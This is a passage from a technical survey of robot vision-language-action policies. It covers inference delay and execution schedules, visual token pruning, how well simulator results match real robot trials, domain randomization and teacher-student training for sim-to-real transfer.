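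When the target barely moved, a 200-millisecond delay with pauses changed π0.5's success by only a few percentage points. When the target moved at 10 centimetres per second, a 100-millisecond delay reduced set-down success from 71.5% to 40.5% and grasping success from 86.5% to 74.0%. Set-down requires precision because the centre of the bowl must land within 3 centimetres of the centre of the plate. At that speed, the plate moves an extra 2 centimetres if the robot acts on input that is 200 milliseconds older. The release task leaves more room for error because the basket's opening is 12.2 centimetres wide.

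Release success drops because of the pauses instead. With a 200-millisecond delay, the pauses lowered π0.5's average approach speed by 34%, and the hand fell behind the basket. Synchronous and lazy execution have the same average staleness, so comparing them shows the effect of the pauses. At 10 centimetres per second, switching to lazy execution raised release success from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57% to 92% for MolmoAct2, but only from 30% to 32% for GR00T.

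Continuous updating helped most with set-down. With the plate moving at 12.5 centimetres per second, π0.5 succeeded in 51.5% of attempts when it had no inference delay and executed five actions per image. With a 50-millisecond delay and continuous updating, it succeeded in 70.0%. It did better despite the delay because its images were 50 milliseconds old on average instead of 100. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, neither asynchronous schedule consistently restored set-down or grasping to the success rates achieved without delay.

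Wen and colleagues summarize these results by treating delay as if it made the target move faster. Success at speed $v$ is then roughly what it would be without inference delay at speed $\lambda v$, with

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{\bar{s} - \bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average staleness, $\bar{s}_0$ is its value without inference delay, and $I$ is the number of steps the robot spends waiting for each chunk. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ measure sensitivity to stale images and to pauses. Putting π0.5's fitted values into the formula for a 200-millisecond delay gives:

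| Task | $a$ (stale images) | $b$ (pauses) | $\lambda$ with pauses | $\lambda$ without pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Set-down | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Grasping | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

So with pauses, the delay makes opening the drawer about as hard as if the cabinet moved twice as fast, and removing the pauses eliminates the effect. For delays not used in the fitting, the formula's typical error was 5.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 from random variation alone. The formula fits GR00T badly, and some of its coefficients for that model are negative. GR00T also succeeded in only 52% of release attempts when the basket was nearly still but started in unfamiliar places, so part of its difficulty was unrelated to timing.

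Unfamiliar input affects the other models too, because they learned from demonstrations with stationary objects. Even without inference delay, π0.5 succeeded in only 5% to 46% of attempts at the highest speed, depending on the task. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated two tasks in another simulator with DynamicVLA, a policy trained on moving objects. Delay still reduced performance, and with a 240-millisecond delay and pauses, release success fell to 50% at 13 centimetres per second instead of 21. Pauses were the main problem for DynamicVLA in grasping, although they had hardly affected π0.5 there, so a task's sensitivity also depends on the policy.

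On a real SO-101 arm, MolmoAct2 succeeded in every attempt with stationary objects, even with a delay of 467 milliseconds. With a delay of 267 milliseconds, it dropped a small bag into a bowl moving at 5 centimetres per second in two of five attempts with synchronous execution, four of five with lazy and all five with continuous. This order matches the simulation, but five attempts per method is very few. If continuous and synchronous execution were equally good and seven of their ten combined attempts succeeded, all five continuous attempts would succeed by chance about one time in twelve.

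### Policies that expect a delay

A robot can misjudge a stationary cup if its hand has moved since the last image. Agouzoul tested this with SmolVLA in LIBERO's static scenes, giving the model images up to 20 control steps old. With ordinary asynchronous execution, the model succeeded in about 61% of attempts without delay and 10% to 12% with a 20-step delay.

The study compared four remedies. The first, real-time chunking, treats the actions the robot will execute during inference as fixed and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. It had the highest success rate without delay, about 75%, but fell to 20% at a delay of 20 steps. A second version, which learns to do this in training, fell from about 60% to between 25% and 33%. The third remedy, VLASH, gives the model the arm's position at the time the new chunk begins. Its success rate stayed at about 55% when it was trained for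 delays of up to 8 or 16 steps, but this test used the arm's true future position, which a real robot would have to predict.

The fourth, A2C2, runs a small second network at every control step to correct the old chunk using the newest image. It was the best method from 4 steps upward and still succeeded in about 58% of attempts at 20. The correction took 7 milliseconds, compared with 405 for the full model. However, *Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested A2C2 as a comparison method on real robots, where it succeeded in 40% of attempts and ordinary SmolVLA in 65%.

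*DelayOPSD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm from delay depends on which situations the robot gets into. It compared the actions SmolVLA chose when given images taken 10 steps apart. The average squared difference between the actions was 0.005 on recorded demonstrations. On the delayed policy's own runs, it was 0.047 in successful attempts and 0.37 in failed ones. Demonstrations therefore contain few examples of the situations in which a delayed robot needs help.

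The method trains the policy on its own delayed runs. At each new computation, it records the old image, the actions the robot is about to execute and the image from the moment the new chunk of actions takes effect. A copy of the original policy, the teacher, receives the later image. The student receives only the old image and the planned actions, and learns to produce the movements the teacher would choose. The finished policy needs no extra network when it runs.

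With a delay of 10 steps (half a second) in LIBERO, this raised SmolVLA's success rate from 70.4% to 78.7%, compared with 83.4% for synchronous execution. π0.5's success rate rose from 86.6% to 95.9%, compared with 97.6% for synchronous execution. When SmolVLA trained on demonstrations with the same teacher, it reached only 70.2%. The simulator freezes time during inference, so the synchronous figures include no penalty for pausing.

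Kim and colleagues then ran π0.5 on a real YAM arm that had to put a ball in a drawer or a basket, again with a half-second delay and 100 attempts per method. The arm succeeded in 46% of attempts with ordinary asynchronous execution and 62% after the new training. The 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gain is 2 to 30 points. Synchronous execution succeeded in 59% of attempts but took 41 seconds per success instead of 30. The new training used demonstrations and 100 recorded runs of the same two tasks, so extra practice may account for some of the gain.

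### Dropping visual tokens to save time

Pruning for speed tries to remove as many tokens as possible without lowering the success rate, whereas the pruning that removes distracting tokens tries to raise it. *ACTPRUNE* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) chooses which tokens to keep before the vision encoder runs, using the action chunk the model has just produced. In the fixed camera's image, it keeps the patches along the hand's expected path and those that matter to the task. In the wrist camera's image, it calculates how the view should shift as the hand moves and merges the patches that show nothing new. After the encoder runs, a second round of pruning removes more tokens.

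OpenVLA-OFT ran 1.61 times as fast in LIBERO with a quarter of its tokens, as inference time fell from 86 to 54 milliseconds. Its success rate went from 96.5% to 96.1%. At 20 control steps per second, both inference times round up to two steps, so the robot might not react any sooner. At 50 steps per second, the delay would fall from five steps to three.

π0.5 gained almost nothing. With a quarter of its tokens it needed 38% fewer arithmetic operations but ran only 1.03 times as fast, and success fell from 96.6% to 91.8%. The cost of refining an action chunk doesn't depend on the number of visual tokens. When Li and colleagues profiled an unoptimized π0.5 for *FlashVLA*, this refinement took 75% of inference time. If it stays fixed, removing all the other work could make the model at most 1/0.75, or 1.33, times as fast. *FlashVLA* speeds up the refinement instead, by working on several future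 chunks at once so that each pass through the network finishes one. In LIBERO, this cut the average time per action from 53.8 to 22.1 milliseconds without dropping any visual tokens, and success was 97.8%, compared with 96.9% for ordinary π0.5.

Liu and colleagues report speedups of up to 1.99 times for their pruning method. They also explain why pruning methods designed for describing images can fail on robots. In OpenVLA, the tokens that receive the most attention while the model processes the image and instruction overlap by only about 50% with those that receive the most while it generates movements. A method that selects tokens using attention from only the first stage can therefore discard the part of the image that shows where to grip.

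LIBERO may also make pruning look safer than it is. On VLABench, a simulated benchmark with more varied scenes, Moon and colleagues found that halving the tokens reduced π0.5's success from 42.0% to 26.3%. On a real Franka arm, it reduced success from 60% to 50% and saved only 8 of 175 milliseconds. With 40 attempts per method, a difference of 10 points could easily be chance. But success fell further, to 37.5%, when the model kept a quarter of its tokens, and to 15% when it kept an eighth.

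### When a faster, poorer view wins

Faster reactions can be worth more than a fully up-to-date interpretation of the scene. Yan and colleagues split UniVLA into a slow part that interprets the image and instruction, and a fast part that generates movements. The fast part runs at every control step using the latest arm position and recent actions, but the interpretation it uses may be up to about a second old. In LIBERO, where the simulation pauses while the model computes, the split lowered average success from 95.2% to 93.8%. On two real arms, it raised success from 78.3% to 93.3% over six tasks with ten attempts each. The full model could produce 3.4 outputs per second, and the fast part 35.6.

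Speed may not explain the whole improvement, because the split version had also trained with outdated interpretations and received its recent actions as extra input. A2C2 was even faster in the same tests but succeeded in only 40% of attempts.

A robot may also react sooner without giving up any detail. Wen and colleagues estimated the delay of π0.5 on several computers, chose the best schedule for each, and measured set-down success in simulation with the plate moving at 7.5 centimetres per second. With an RTX 4090 connected over fast Wi-Fi, the delay was 38 milliseconds and success was 95.0%. With a more powerful H100 in a distant data centre, the delay was 218 milliseconds and success was 41.5%. The model received images from the same two cameras in both cases.

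## Matched tests in simulation and on real robots

Simulated results like those for the moving plate can guide the choice of a computer or a policy only if real robots would rank the options the same way. Researchers check this with matched tests, in which they copy a real place in a simulator, run the same policies from the same starting positions in both, and compare the scores. The order of the policies and the size of the performance gap are separate results. An engineer choosing among five policies needs only the order, but someone deciding whether an arm may work beside people needs to know how often the real arm fails.

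### Measuring agreement

Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated rate, and $N$ the number of policies. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s positions in them and there are no ties, then

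$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes account of how much each ranking mistake would cost:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The best possible MMRV is therefore 0.

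Suppose five policies lift a cup at these rates:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 30% |
| E | 20% | 10% |

Only C and D are out of place, each by one position, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 2)/(5 \times 24) = 0.9$. Their real rates differ by 0.2, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.08. With the rates in percentage points, the Pearson correlation is $1980/\sqrt{2920 \times 1720} = 0.88$.

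All three results look good even though the simulated rates are 22 points too low on average. A simulator that halved every real rate would score perfectly on all three. MMRV also ignores where in the ranking a mistake occurs. If the simulator had swapped A and B instead of C and D, MMRV would still be 0.08, but an engineer who trusted the simulator would install an arm that fails 30% of the time instead of one that fails 10% of the time. With only five policies, a random simulated order would still give a $\rho$ of at least 0.9 about one time in 24.

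How well simulated and real results agree depends heavily on whether the simulator copies the real task. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with scores on real robots. With simulations designed for the same tasks as the real trials, the correlation was 0.895.

### Sliding along walls

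An early matched test showed that a single simulator setting can spoil the comparison between simulated and real runs. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a lab room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. Nine policies steered a small wheeled robot to given points. Some used a depth camera, some used a colour camera, and some estimated depth from colour images. Each policy made 45 runs in the real room and 45 in the simulated one. The real runs took 40.5 hours in total, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

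With the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. This happened because the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, which some policies had learned to use as a shortcut, while the real robot stopped on contact.

Kadian and colleagues tried every combination of sliding on or off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulation agreed best with the real robot when sliding was off and there was no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a score that also rewards short paths. Ranking the policies by that score in simulation put 5 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, down from 9. The policies were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the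 simulator settings. The researchers chose these settings because they gave the highest correlation for these nine policies in this room, and agreement could be lower for other policies or rooms.

Better images would not have removed the shortcut. Scan quality did affect the correlation, though, which fell by 23% when the researchers deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces.

### Finding a couch in six homes

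*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of finding an object, such as a couch, in an unfamiliar home. The end-to-end policy was a single network that turned camera images into movements. The modular system used a network trained on real photographs to label objects in the camera image. It placed these labels on a map with 5-centimetre cells, and a second network chose where on the map to search. The classical system built the same map but always headed for the nearest unexplored area. A wheeled robot made 60 attempts with each method across six homes.

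The modular system succeeded in 81% of simulated and 90% of real attempts, and the classical system in 78% and 80%. The published figures for the end-to-end approach are 77% in simulation and 23% in real homes, but they come from different policies. Gervet and colleagues trained four variants, and the one they tested in the six homes had scored 48% in simulation, so its success rate fell by about 25 percentage points rather than the 54 that the published figures suggest.

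They chose that variant after a matched test in one home. The four variants succeeded in 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of attempts in a simulated copy of the home, and in 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% of attempts in the real one. The correlation is −0.91, and the variant with the best simulated score was one of the two worst in the real home. These rates are rough because each variant had only ten attempts. The two variants that did better in the real home labelled objects with a network trained on real images, which worked less well on simulated images.

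Gervet and colleagues tested that labelling step in both directions, which helps in judging the overload explanation. A network trained on simulated images dropped from 0.45 to 0.10 on a standard accuracy score when tested on real images. A network trained on real images dropped from 0.50 to 0.35 when tested on simulated ones. If excess detail were the only problem, the second network should have done well on the simulated images. Unfamiliarity explains both drops, and the second may have been smaller because the real training photographs were more varied.

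The modular system scored similarly in simulation and reality but failed for different reasons. Five of its six real failures came from the depth sensor. Mirrors and televisions produced false readings, and noise near a door frame could make a doorway look blocked on the map. The simulator provided perfect depth readings, so it couldn't reproduce these errors. More than half of the simulated failures came from mislabelled objects, which caused no failures in the real homes. An engineer working from the simulated failures would have improved the labels instead of the depth readings.

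### Better transfer from simpler physics

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested whether such problems could be addressed by making simulators less realistic rather than more. They used three four-legged robots, the A1, AlienGo and Spot. The task was again to reach a given point indoors. Once a second, the policy received a depth image and the direction of the goal, and set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

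The researchers trained policies in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, each with two versions of the robot's motion. In the "dynamic" version, a controller turned the speeds the policy chose into forces at the leg joints, and the simulator calculated the contact between feet and floor 240 times a second. In the "kinematic" version, the simulator moved the whole robot, without simulating its legs, directly to where those speeds would take it, or left it in place if it would hit something.

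Kinematic training generally gave better results than dynamic training, even when the test used full physics. For example, the A1 succeeded in 62.1% of these tests when trained kinematically in iGibson, compared with 24.2% when trained dynamically there.

Only Spot took part in the physical trials. It walked five routes, averaging 10 metres, through an office lobby that had not appeared in training. Three separately trained policies of each kind gave 15 attempts per row:

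| Training simulator | Motion in training | Real success | Commands per attempt | Times within 20 cm of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | Dynamic | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson | Dynamic | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat | Kinematic | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| iGibson | Kinematic | 100% | 33.1 | 4.5 |

In a scanned copy of the lobby, the dynamic policies from Habitat succeeded in 60% of attempts and those from iGibson in 20%, but in the real lobby the iGibson policies did better.

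Truong and colleagues give two reasons why simpler physics worked better. First, it makes training faster. In Habitat, the A1 completed 500 million steps of kinematic training in three days, but only 50 million steps of dynamic training in seven. Second, policies overfit to inaccurate physics. A dynamic A1 policy trained in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of tests there and 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same underlying physics engine. On the real Spot, dynamic policies chose lower speeds and often got stuck near obstacles, perhaps because the simulated legs had been unstable at higher speeds. The comparison doesn't show how much each reason contributed, because the kinematic policies had both simpler physics and about ten times as many training steps.

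It also doesn't show that simple images are better than realistic ones. Policies in both groups learned from depth images of the same scanned buildings, and none used colour. The researchers simplified the robot's motion instead, which they could do because Spot comes with a controller that handles balance and footsteps. They accept that tasks such as walking itself or handling objects with fingers need accurate physics.

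A small model based on measurements of the real Spot robot was more useful than a detailed simulation of its legs. The researchers measured how far Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed in 6,000 trials, then added errors of that size to kinematic training. Success stayed at 100%, and the path-efficiency score rose from 82.7% to as much as 88.8%.

### Simulators built from scans

For robot arms that work from colour images, researchers now build simulators from video of the real scene. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) film a room for a few minutes, then use software to fit many small coloured discs to the footage until the rendered discs reproduce what the camera recorded. This technique, called Gaussian splatting, supplies the images, while a conventional physics engine calculates contacts using surfaces extracted from the discs. A new scene takes less than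 20 minutes of human work.

Several VLAs each made 20 real and 50 simulated attempts in each of six scenes. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 across scenes, with a low of 0.81. Nearly all the same policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, although some did well on the real arm and others did poorly. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence of real performance, and small differences between high scores may be meaningless.

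The good agreement required extra training. The policies had learned from real images, and their first scores in the reconstructed scenes did not rank them reliably. Jain and colleagues then trained each policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data, taken from other scenes. This corrected the ranking, but much longer training worsened the agreement again.

To find out what had gone wrong, Jain and colleagues connected a real arm to the simulator and ran one VLA on three tasks. Performance fell by about 25% with simulated images and real arm movement, but did not fall with real images and simulated arm movement. They conclude that images were the main source of error. However, the objects in the simulated images were simulated too, so errors in how they slid or tipped may have contributed. The reconstructed images probably contained less detail than real ones,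 since they lacked the shadows that objects cast on each other. As with the labelling network in the six homes, less detail did not make the input easier for a policy trained on real images.

Reconstructed scenes usually preserve the order of policies better than their success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all cases but one. *SimFoundry* (2026) has a more extreme example, a task of stacking dishes:

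| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.883 and the MMRV is 0. Yet π0 looks unreliable and much worse than π0.5 in simulation, even though both succeeded every time on the real arm.

Predicting individual attempts is harder than ranking policies. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) compared real and simulated scores for one policy at a time, across different objects and starting positions. The average correlation was 0.72 for one policy and 0.59 in another experiment. Combining many simulated attempts with fewer real ones could cut the real trials by only 20% to 25% without losing precision.

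### Simulators that generate video

A learned video model can replace both the renderer and the physics engine. It takes the current camera images and the policy's chosen movements and generates the next images, which the policy then responds to. The model keeps no exact record of where objects are, so a person or another AI model has to watch the video and judge whether the attempt succeeded.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a VLA for a two-armed robot. The video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

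They also edited the starting images to add soft toys, a coloured cloth under the objects, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then set up the same scenes in reality. For the best policy, the model predicted that toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and an unfamiliar target the most. The real results largely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. This supports the simulated finding that extra objects reduce VLAs' performance relatively little. None of the changes hid or blurred the target, so the trials don't compare the effect of clutter with the effect of losing visual information.

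Generated scenes also let engineers look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one generated video, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. In another, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The researchers reproduced both behaviours with real props. But their simulated attempts lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

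Other video models overrate some policies and underrate others. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models sometimes showed a failed grasp as a success, which makes weak policies look better. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. Both papers used a conventional simulator as the standard, so their own improved models have not yet been shown to be as accurate when compared with real robots.

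How accurate a video model appears can depend on the standard it is compared with. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 for the video model Ctrl-World, based on five versions of π0.5 and with a conventional simulator as the standard. When Jain and colleagues compared Ctrl-World with real trials, its videos showed false details during contact with objects, and it ranked policies badly, with an MMRV of 0.22. Versions of one policy with clearly different abilities are easier to rank than several different policies in varied real rooms. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a video model may also misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits the model's errors. A policy that learned to rely on grasps that succeed only in the generated video would be another case of the wall-sliding problem.

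### How realistic a simulator has to be

The strongest recent case for realism comes from *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). It compared five VLAs on a real arm and in three simulators, with 1,115 real attempts. For each policy, the researchers set the least harmful kind of change to 0 and the most harmful to 1, then averaged over the policies:

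| | Blur, contrast and lighting | Object layout | Wording of the instruction | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

REALM came closest to the real pattern and ranked the policies most accurately, with an average $\rho$ of 0.70, against 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. The researchers attribute this to its greater realism. But the three run on different simulation software and differ in more than their images, so the comparison can't show how much the images mattered.

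On the real arm, changes to the image hurt performance less than a new layout or an unfamiliar object did, but in some of the LIBERO tests, blur was among the most harmful disturbances. The studies used different strengths of blur, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Until someone matches the strengths, we can't tell from simulated tests which sensor problems matter most on hardware.

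Jain and colleagues isolated the effect of images by changing only how their scenes looked. After the extra training, even scenes without surface textures gave fairly good agreement, though Gaussian splatting gave the best. The simulation doesn't always have to copy the real place exactly, either. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between picking scores in its own simulated scenes and results from 752 real trials in a separate benchmark.

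Much of the disagreement disappears when simulators for training are judged separately from simulators for testing. Truong and colleagues needed a simulator that would produce a good policy, so speed mattered more than simulating the robot's legs accurately. A simulator for testing has to make policies fail where they would fail in reality. Kadian and colleagues achieved this by changing one collision rule, without improving the images. For the robot in the six homes, a test simulator would have needed to reproduce the false depth readings caused by mirrors. With perfect colour images alone, it would still have missed five of the robot's six real failures.

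## Robot trials of training methods for real sensor input

Engineers can train a policy to tolerate the differences between simulated and real images instead of building a simulator that reproduces every mirror and patch of glare. Two trials by overlapping teams from NVIDIA and several universities show how well this can work. In *VIRAL*, Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to carry objects between two tables. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained one to open doors, using a policy called DoorMan. Both teams trained their policy entirely in simulation, then ran it on a Unitree G1 robot using images from an ordinary colour camera. Each policy relied on several training methods, so its success on the real robot doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, the researchers left out one method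 at a time, mostly in simulation.

### Varying the simulator at random

For about a decade, researchers have used domain randomization to train camera-based policies. Early work, including a well-known 2017 paper by Josh Tobin and others, gave simulated objects random colours instead of trying to make them look real. Newer simulators can vary much more. DoorMan trained with many simulated robots in parallel, each with its own door. The doors came in five types and differed in size, handle position, hinge damping and the force needed to turn the handle. The simulator covered every surface with randomly chosen materials and lit the scenes with 5,233 images representing different places and times of day. It also added motion blur and shifted the camera slightly. None of the scenes copied where the real robot would later work.

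In the real trials, the robot started a metre from a door, facing up to 17 degrees off course, and had to end up a metre beyond it. DoorMan succeeded in 83% of attempts. People controlling the same robot through a virtual reality headset succeeded in 80% if they had months of experience and 60% if they had less than a day. Chance could easily produce the three-point lead over the experienced operators, even if each had made 100 attempts. The operators also couldn't feel the spring in the handle or the hinge, so the comparison partly measures the limits of remote control.

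Xue and colleagues then trained versions of DoorMan with less variety and ran each on 120 doors it had not seen, apparently in simulation:

| Variation in training | Push door, lever | Pull door, lever | Push door, bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain grey surfaces) | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Solid colours and lighting | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| A tenth of the materials | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% |
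| A tenth of the materials, and lighting | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All materials | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All materials, and lighting | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Training on plain grey doors produced by far the worst policy, and training on the most varied images produced the best, which suggests that the amount of detail in the images was not the problem. Varying solid colours and lighting, roughly the method of 2017, raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%. The first tenth of the realistic materials provided most of their benefit, and with 120 attempts per result, some of the remaining difference could be chance.

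VIRAL's results support the same conclusion. Across 200 simulated attempts, training without any visual variation lowered success by 35% relative to the full method. Varying the materials, the lighting and the camera's position helped most. But the test scenes contained the same kinds of variation as the full training, so the result shows that a policy copes better with changes it has trained on, not how it would cope with an effect nobody thought to include, such as a mirror.

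### How wide to make the ranges

Engineers can measure some differences between the simulation and the real robot and remove them before randomizing the simulator's settings. In the VIRAL project, Xue and colleagues played the same grasping movement on the real hand and the simulated one, then adjusted the simulated fingers' stiffness and damping until the two moved alike. They also compared real and rendered images to align the simulated camera with the real one. They then varied the simulated camera's position around that point, because the camera's position differs slightly between G1 robots and can shift over time on the same robot.

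Training with too wide a range of sensor errors can make a policy overly cautious. Suppose an arm has to set a cup down on a table at no more than 2 centimetres per second, and in each simulated attempt the depth reading is wrong by a fixed, unknown amount of up to $w$ in either direction. To be safe, the arm must slow to that speed by the time the cup is $w$ above the reported height of the table. If the real camera is exact, the arm covers the last $w$ slowly without needing to. At 2 centimetres per second, this takes half a second if $w$ is 1 centimetre and two and a half seconds if $w$ is 5 centimetres.

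The policy may even learn to stand still instead of attempting the task. If a success scores 1 point, a broken cup scores -1 and standing still scores 0, an attempt scores better on average than standing still only when the cup survives more than half the time. Adding very hard conditions to training can push the average survival rate below half. The policy will then learn to stand still in both hard and easy conditions, unless it can distinguish between them.

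DoorMan's training had a similar problem, caused by clumsy early attempts rather than wide ranges. Robots that grasped the handle badly received penalties for collisions and high forces, so they learned to stay away from it. Xue and colleagues solved this by saving snapshots of robots that had reached later stages, such as holding the handle, and starting some attempts from those snapshots. With the latest 100 snapshots of each stage, the robots learned every stage in about 1,700 rounds of training. They needed more than 4,000 rounds with 10 snapshots per stage, and failed without any.

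Another option is to start with small variations and increase them. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a four-legged robot this way. They multiplied the size of the random disturbances, along with some of the penalties, by a factor $c$ that grew according to

$$c_{k+1} = c_k^{\,0.98}.$$

If $c$ starts at 0.1, it reaches 0.74 after 100 rounds and then approaches 1. The gradual increase gives the policy time to learn the task before it becomes hard. It doesn't help if the final ranges are too wide, since an arm with an uncertainty of 5 centimetres still has to move very slowly.

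Domain randomization deals with irrelevant input and with unfamiliar input that the engineers can foresee. VIRAL's training also varied the camera's delay, which prepares the policy for out-of-date images, although this was one of the variations that helped less. None of this shortens the time the robot needs to process an image. VIRAL's network ran on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, so the trial doesn't show whether a computer small enough for the robot to carry could process images fast enough.

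### Learning from a teacher with perfect information

Drawing images makes a simulation at least ten times slower, so learning by trial and error from images is expensive. VIRAL and DoorMan both avoid most of this cost by training two policies, a teacher that uses privileged information and a student that uses realistic sensors. VIRAL's training had these steps:

1. The teacher received the exact positions of the objects and tables, the forces on the robot's fingertips and the current stage of the task. It learned by reinforcement learning on 16 graphics processors, without any images. A separate, finished controller handled balance and walking.
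2. The student received colour images and the body readings available on the real robot. At each step, the simulator also computed what the teacher would do in the same situation, and the student learned to match it. This took 64 graphics processors.
3. The researchers copied the student to the real robot without further training.

In the second step, the student reduces the average squared difference between its action and the teacher's,

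$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\pi_T(s) - \pi_S(z)\|^2\,\big],$$

where $\pi_T(s)$ is the teacher's action given its exact information and $\pi_S(z)$ is the student's action given its observation. The teacher controlled half of the simulated robots and the student controlled the other half. When the teacher controlled all of them, the error fell faster, but the finished student did badly in a second simulator and on the real robot. It had never practised correcting its own mistakes, which is the problem of compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell described.

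This method also makes it easier for the student to learn to ignore irrelevant detail. The teacher never receives the colour of the tablecloth, so its action stays the same when the simulator changes the cloth. At every step, the student therefore gets a correct action that doesn't depend on the cloth, while a robot learning by trial and error gets only a reward, often many steps later.

On the real robot, VIRAL's student had to repeatedly walk to a table, put down an object, pick up another and turn around. It succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 82% to 96%. An operator with more than 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time but took 21.4 seconds per cycle, compared with the student's 20.2. An operator with about an hour of practice succeeded in 73% of attempts. The researchers also changed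 the lighting, the tablecloth, the height of the table and the objects, and report that the robot still completed the task.

### When the student can't see enough

A student can't copy an action that depends on something it has no way to observe. Suppose a kettle hides the cup from the camera, and the cup is equally often 5 centimetres to the left or to the right of the kettle's centre. The teacher knows where the cup is and reaches to the correct side. The student receives the same image in both cases. If it reaches $d$ centimetres to the right of the centre, its average squared error is

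$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5-d)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(5+d)^2 = 25 + d^2,$$

which is smallest when $d = 0$. The best possible imitation is to reach straight for the kettle.

The same thing happens in general. For any student,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|a_T - \pi_S(z)\|^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|a_T - \mathbb{E}[a_T \mid z]\|^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathbb{E}[a_T \mid z] - \pi_S(z)\|^2\big],$$

where $a_T$ is the teacher's action. Training can reduce the second term to zero, and the student then outputs the average of the actions the teacher might take, given what the student can see. The first term is 25 in the example, and neither a larger network nor more practice can reduce it. Only a better observation can. A memory of earlier images may be enough, for instance if the cup was visible before the robot moved, and in VIRAL's tests students with a memory did better than those without.

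A person in the student's position would lean to one side to look behind the kettle. The teacher never demonstrates this because it is already given the cup's position. This problem limited DoorMan's student, which stalled at a 50% to 70% success rate in simulation, although its teachers succeeded in 80% to 90% of attempts.

Xue and colleagues therefore let the student continue by trial and error. It made groups of attempts, mainly earning 1 for passing through the door and 0 for failing, with small penalties for jerky movement. For attempt $i$ with total reward $R_i$, the training algorithm computed

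$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

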